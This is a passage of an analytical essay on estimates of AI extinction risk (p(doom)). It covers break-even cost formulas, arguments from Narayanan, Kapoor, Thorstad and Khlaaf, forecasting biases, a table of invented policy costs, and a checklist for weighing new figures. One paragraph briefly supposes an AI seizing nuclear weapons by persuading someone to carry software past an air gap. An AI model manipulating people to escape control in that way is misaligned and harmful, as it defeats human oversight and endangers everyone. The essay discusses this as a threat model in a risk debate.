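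Ignoring a risk also assumes something about its probability. Let *p* be the chance of extinction from AI, *f* the fraction of that risk that a measure would remove, *L* the loss if extinction happened, and *C* the cost of the measure. The measure is worth its cost if:

*p* × *f* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a $10 billion programme of testing and research would remove 1% of the risk. If we count only the 8.3 billion people alive today and value each life at $1 million, the loss *L* is $8,300 trillion, and the programme breaks even at a risk of about 0.012%. A government that turns it down because it considers the risk unknowable is acting as if the risk were below 0.012%, unless it doubts that the programme would work.

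Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government needs more than a favourable calculation before it limits people's freedom. This is a serious argument against halting AI development, but a weak one against funding research.

### Whether the claims have to be falsifiable

Heidy Khlaaf, who was a safety engineer at OpenAI before she joined the AI Now Institute, applies a stricter standard to the claims. In the CNN story that Scripps News ran, she said that science requires claims people can disprove, to avoid "the nature of religious arguments". The story compares predictions of extinction with Elon Musk's plan to send people to Mars. Anyone can ask whether Musk has a working spacecraft or a lander, but it is harder to ask such questions about a superintelligence that would win by methods nobody can imagine.

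Masley (2026) accepts in *AI safety “isn’t scientific” but that doesn’t matter much* that nobody can test the central claims of AI safety as physicists test theirs. He points out that the same is true of nuclear deterrence theory and military forecasts about a war with China, and governments use both. He also argues that a strict standard of testability would exclude good science. For example, if physicists before Einstein had seen an object change speed with no known force acting on it, they would sensibly have looked for an unknown force rather than give up Newton's first law.

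This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the subject as unscientific, but it doesn't support any particular figure. Forecasts of war can at least draw on a long history of wars. Parts of the argument can also be tested. For example, people can check Khlaaf's claim that nuclear facilities are cut off from the public internet. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian nuclear facilities, got in on a USB drive. Anyone whose estimate relies on AI seizing nuclear weapons should therefore explain how the AI would get past this barrier, perhaps by persuading someone to carry the software in.

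### Thorstad's case that the estimates are too high

David Thorstad argues that leading estimates of existential risk are exaggerated as well as uncertain. In his blog series, which includes *Exaggerating the risks part 13*, he examines the arguments for large risks from climate change, power-seeking AI and engineered pandemics, and finds each less convincing than its supporters do.

Tarsney notes that Thorstad mainly argues that the claim that AI systems would seek power lacks support, not that it is false. This limits how far his argument can lower an estimate. Someone who estimated 10% because of the argument for power-seeking should return to the estimate they would have made without it. In 2021, Thorstad put the risk from AI by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million. An estimate that low requires strong reasons to think a catastrophe won't happen, as well as doubts about the reasons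 to think it will.

Thorstad also concludes that people who want to prioritise existential risk should stop arguing that it is already high, because this argument helps their opponents (Vanderbilt University, *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it*, 2023).

This is because there is less future to save if the risk in later centuries is also high. If humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction in every century, it can expect to survive nine more centuries on average (0.9 ÷ 0.1). Removing all of this century's risk raises that to ten. If the risk is 1% in every century, removing this century's risk raises the average from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, although the first removes ten times as much risk.

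The result changes if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 10% this century and 0.1% in each later one, surviving this century would lead to an average of 1,000 centuries, counting this one, so removing the 10% risk would be worth 100 centuries. People who expect AI to be most dangerous while humanity is still learning to control it can therefore resist Thorstad's conclusion, but they have to argue that the later risk would be very low. His argument also concerns the value of future centuries, so it does not weaken the case for protecting people alive today.

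### Biases in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are more often too high than too low. People often become AI researchers because they think AI will change the world, and anyone who believes that can easily believe the change will be terrible. They write that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community. They also think worries about existential risk draw people into forecasting.

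They argue that people who use high estimates to justify restricting freedom should bear the burden of proof, so they deliberately leave aside the reasons why estimates might be too low. This is a poor way to find out how large the risk is, though it may be a fair rule for a debate about restrictions. Estimates might be too low because people who earn their living from AI have a financial reason to think it safe. Forecasters who did well by expecting little change may also go on expecting it, and the tournament's participants underestimated AI progress.

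One of the suspected upward biases may not be an error. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so Narayanan and Kapoor think it is rational for unsure forecasters to pick a number towards the top of their range. They explain in a note that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the mean, which can be well above the median when the range is wide. But the mean is also the right way to sum up one person's uncertainty, as in the debate over Bates's estimate.

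Shared sources make agreement less impressive. If the errors of 100 forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they have all read the same books, averaging their estimates removes no more error than averaging two independent ones:

100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 2

Published figures can make this worse, because anyone who now has to predict other forecasters' answers can start from the 2022 medians and adjust them slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that estimates may therefore converge without any new evidence.

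The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. The philosopher Carissa Véliz also suspects that marketing explains some of the warnings. In *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), she told The Irish Times that technology executives may underrate the danger to themselves because they have fortunes and bunkers. The companies' interests could therefore push their estimates either way.

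Véliz takes the wide spread of predictions as a sign that "we are clueless", but she also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than more pessimistic forecasters. This is reasonable, but it means she can still tell better estimates from worse ones.

Past predictions of doom are another reason to be cautious about these estimates. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the dangers people have expected to destroy civilisation. It argues that the number of similar fears suggests a common social cause, though each prediction should still be judged on its merits.

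These failed predictions are good evidence that frightening ideas spread easily, but weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody would have been left to record a correct prediction (survivorship bias). A better test is to count predictions of disasters that would have left survivors, such as worldwide famine, and ask whether each one that failed did so because it was wrong or because people acted on it.

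### Decisions at 0.1%, 1% and 10%

Even an exact probability would mean different things to different people. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described her p(doom) of 15% as optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower. Asking which choices depend on the number is more useful than trying to make it exact.

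The table uses the earlier formula, again counting only people alive today at $1 million each. The costs and effects are invented.

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Break-even risk | Worth it at 0.1%? | At 1%? | At 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and research | $10 billion | 1% | 0.012% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strict limits on the most capable systems | $5 trillion | 10% | 0.6% | No | Yes | Yes |
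| A long worldwide halt | $50 trillion | 20% | 3% | No | No | Yes |

People whose risk estimates differ by a factor of 100 can still agree on inexpensive policies. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. The reader who said that uncertainty means the risk could be higher as well as lower replied that such policies should also work if the risk is high. Testing and research might meet both conditions, but someone who puts the risk at 10% would not think them enough.

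A person who can't choose between the three probabilities should average them, weighting each by how likely it seems, rather than use the middle one. If they seem equally likely, the average is 3.7%, which is just enough to justify the halt. The decision would then depend on 10% being a serious possibility, so that figure needs the closest examination.

The value placed on the future matters even more. If counting future generations makes the loss a thousand times larger, the halt breaks even at a probability of 0.003%, and all three measures are worth it at all three probabilities. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite reward justifies believing in God. Homeland Security News Wire similarly warns that almost any cost seems acceptable once a calculation includes extinction.

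All of this assumes that the measures reduce the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would increase it. If they are right, a halt would be a mistake whatever the level of risk, and a worse mistake if the risk is higher.

Another reader of their essay pointed out that a government cannot learn from p(doom) how much its own actions would change the risk. If astronomers were certain to deflect every dangerous asteroid, the risk from asteroids would be close to zero, but it would be foolish to stop looking for them. A government deciding whether to adopt a measure needs to compare the risk with the measure to the risk without it.

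### Judging a new figure

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger estimated that AI has a more than 10% chance of causing human extinction within ten years, which is a useful estimate to practise checking.

1. Find the original wording. The Irish Times reported a chance of more than 10% *by 2030* and attributed it to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic. If this was Hubinger's estimate, the article shortened ten years to about four. At a constant annual risk, 10% over ten years would be only about 4% by 2030.
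2. Write down the outcome, the period, any condition and the kind of AI. Hubinger meant extinction, so his figure leaves out disempowerment that people survive.
3. Ask how the person reached the number. If there are steps, check each one. If there are none, treat the number as one person's judgement.
4. Look for biases in both directions. Hubinger works among people who worry about AI, but also for a company that profits from it.
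5. Count the figure as new evidence only if it is independent of earlier ones. Geoffrey Hinton's similar comment the same week adds little.
6. See which decisions would change if the figure were ten times too high. At 1%, the invented table still supports research and strict limits but no longer supports a halt.
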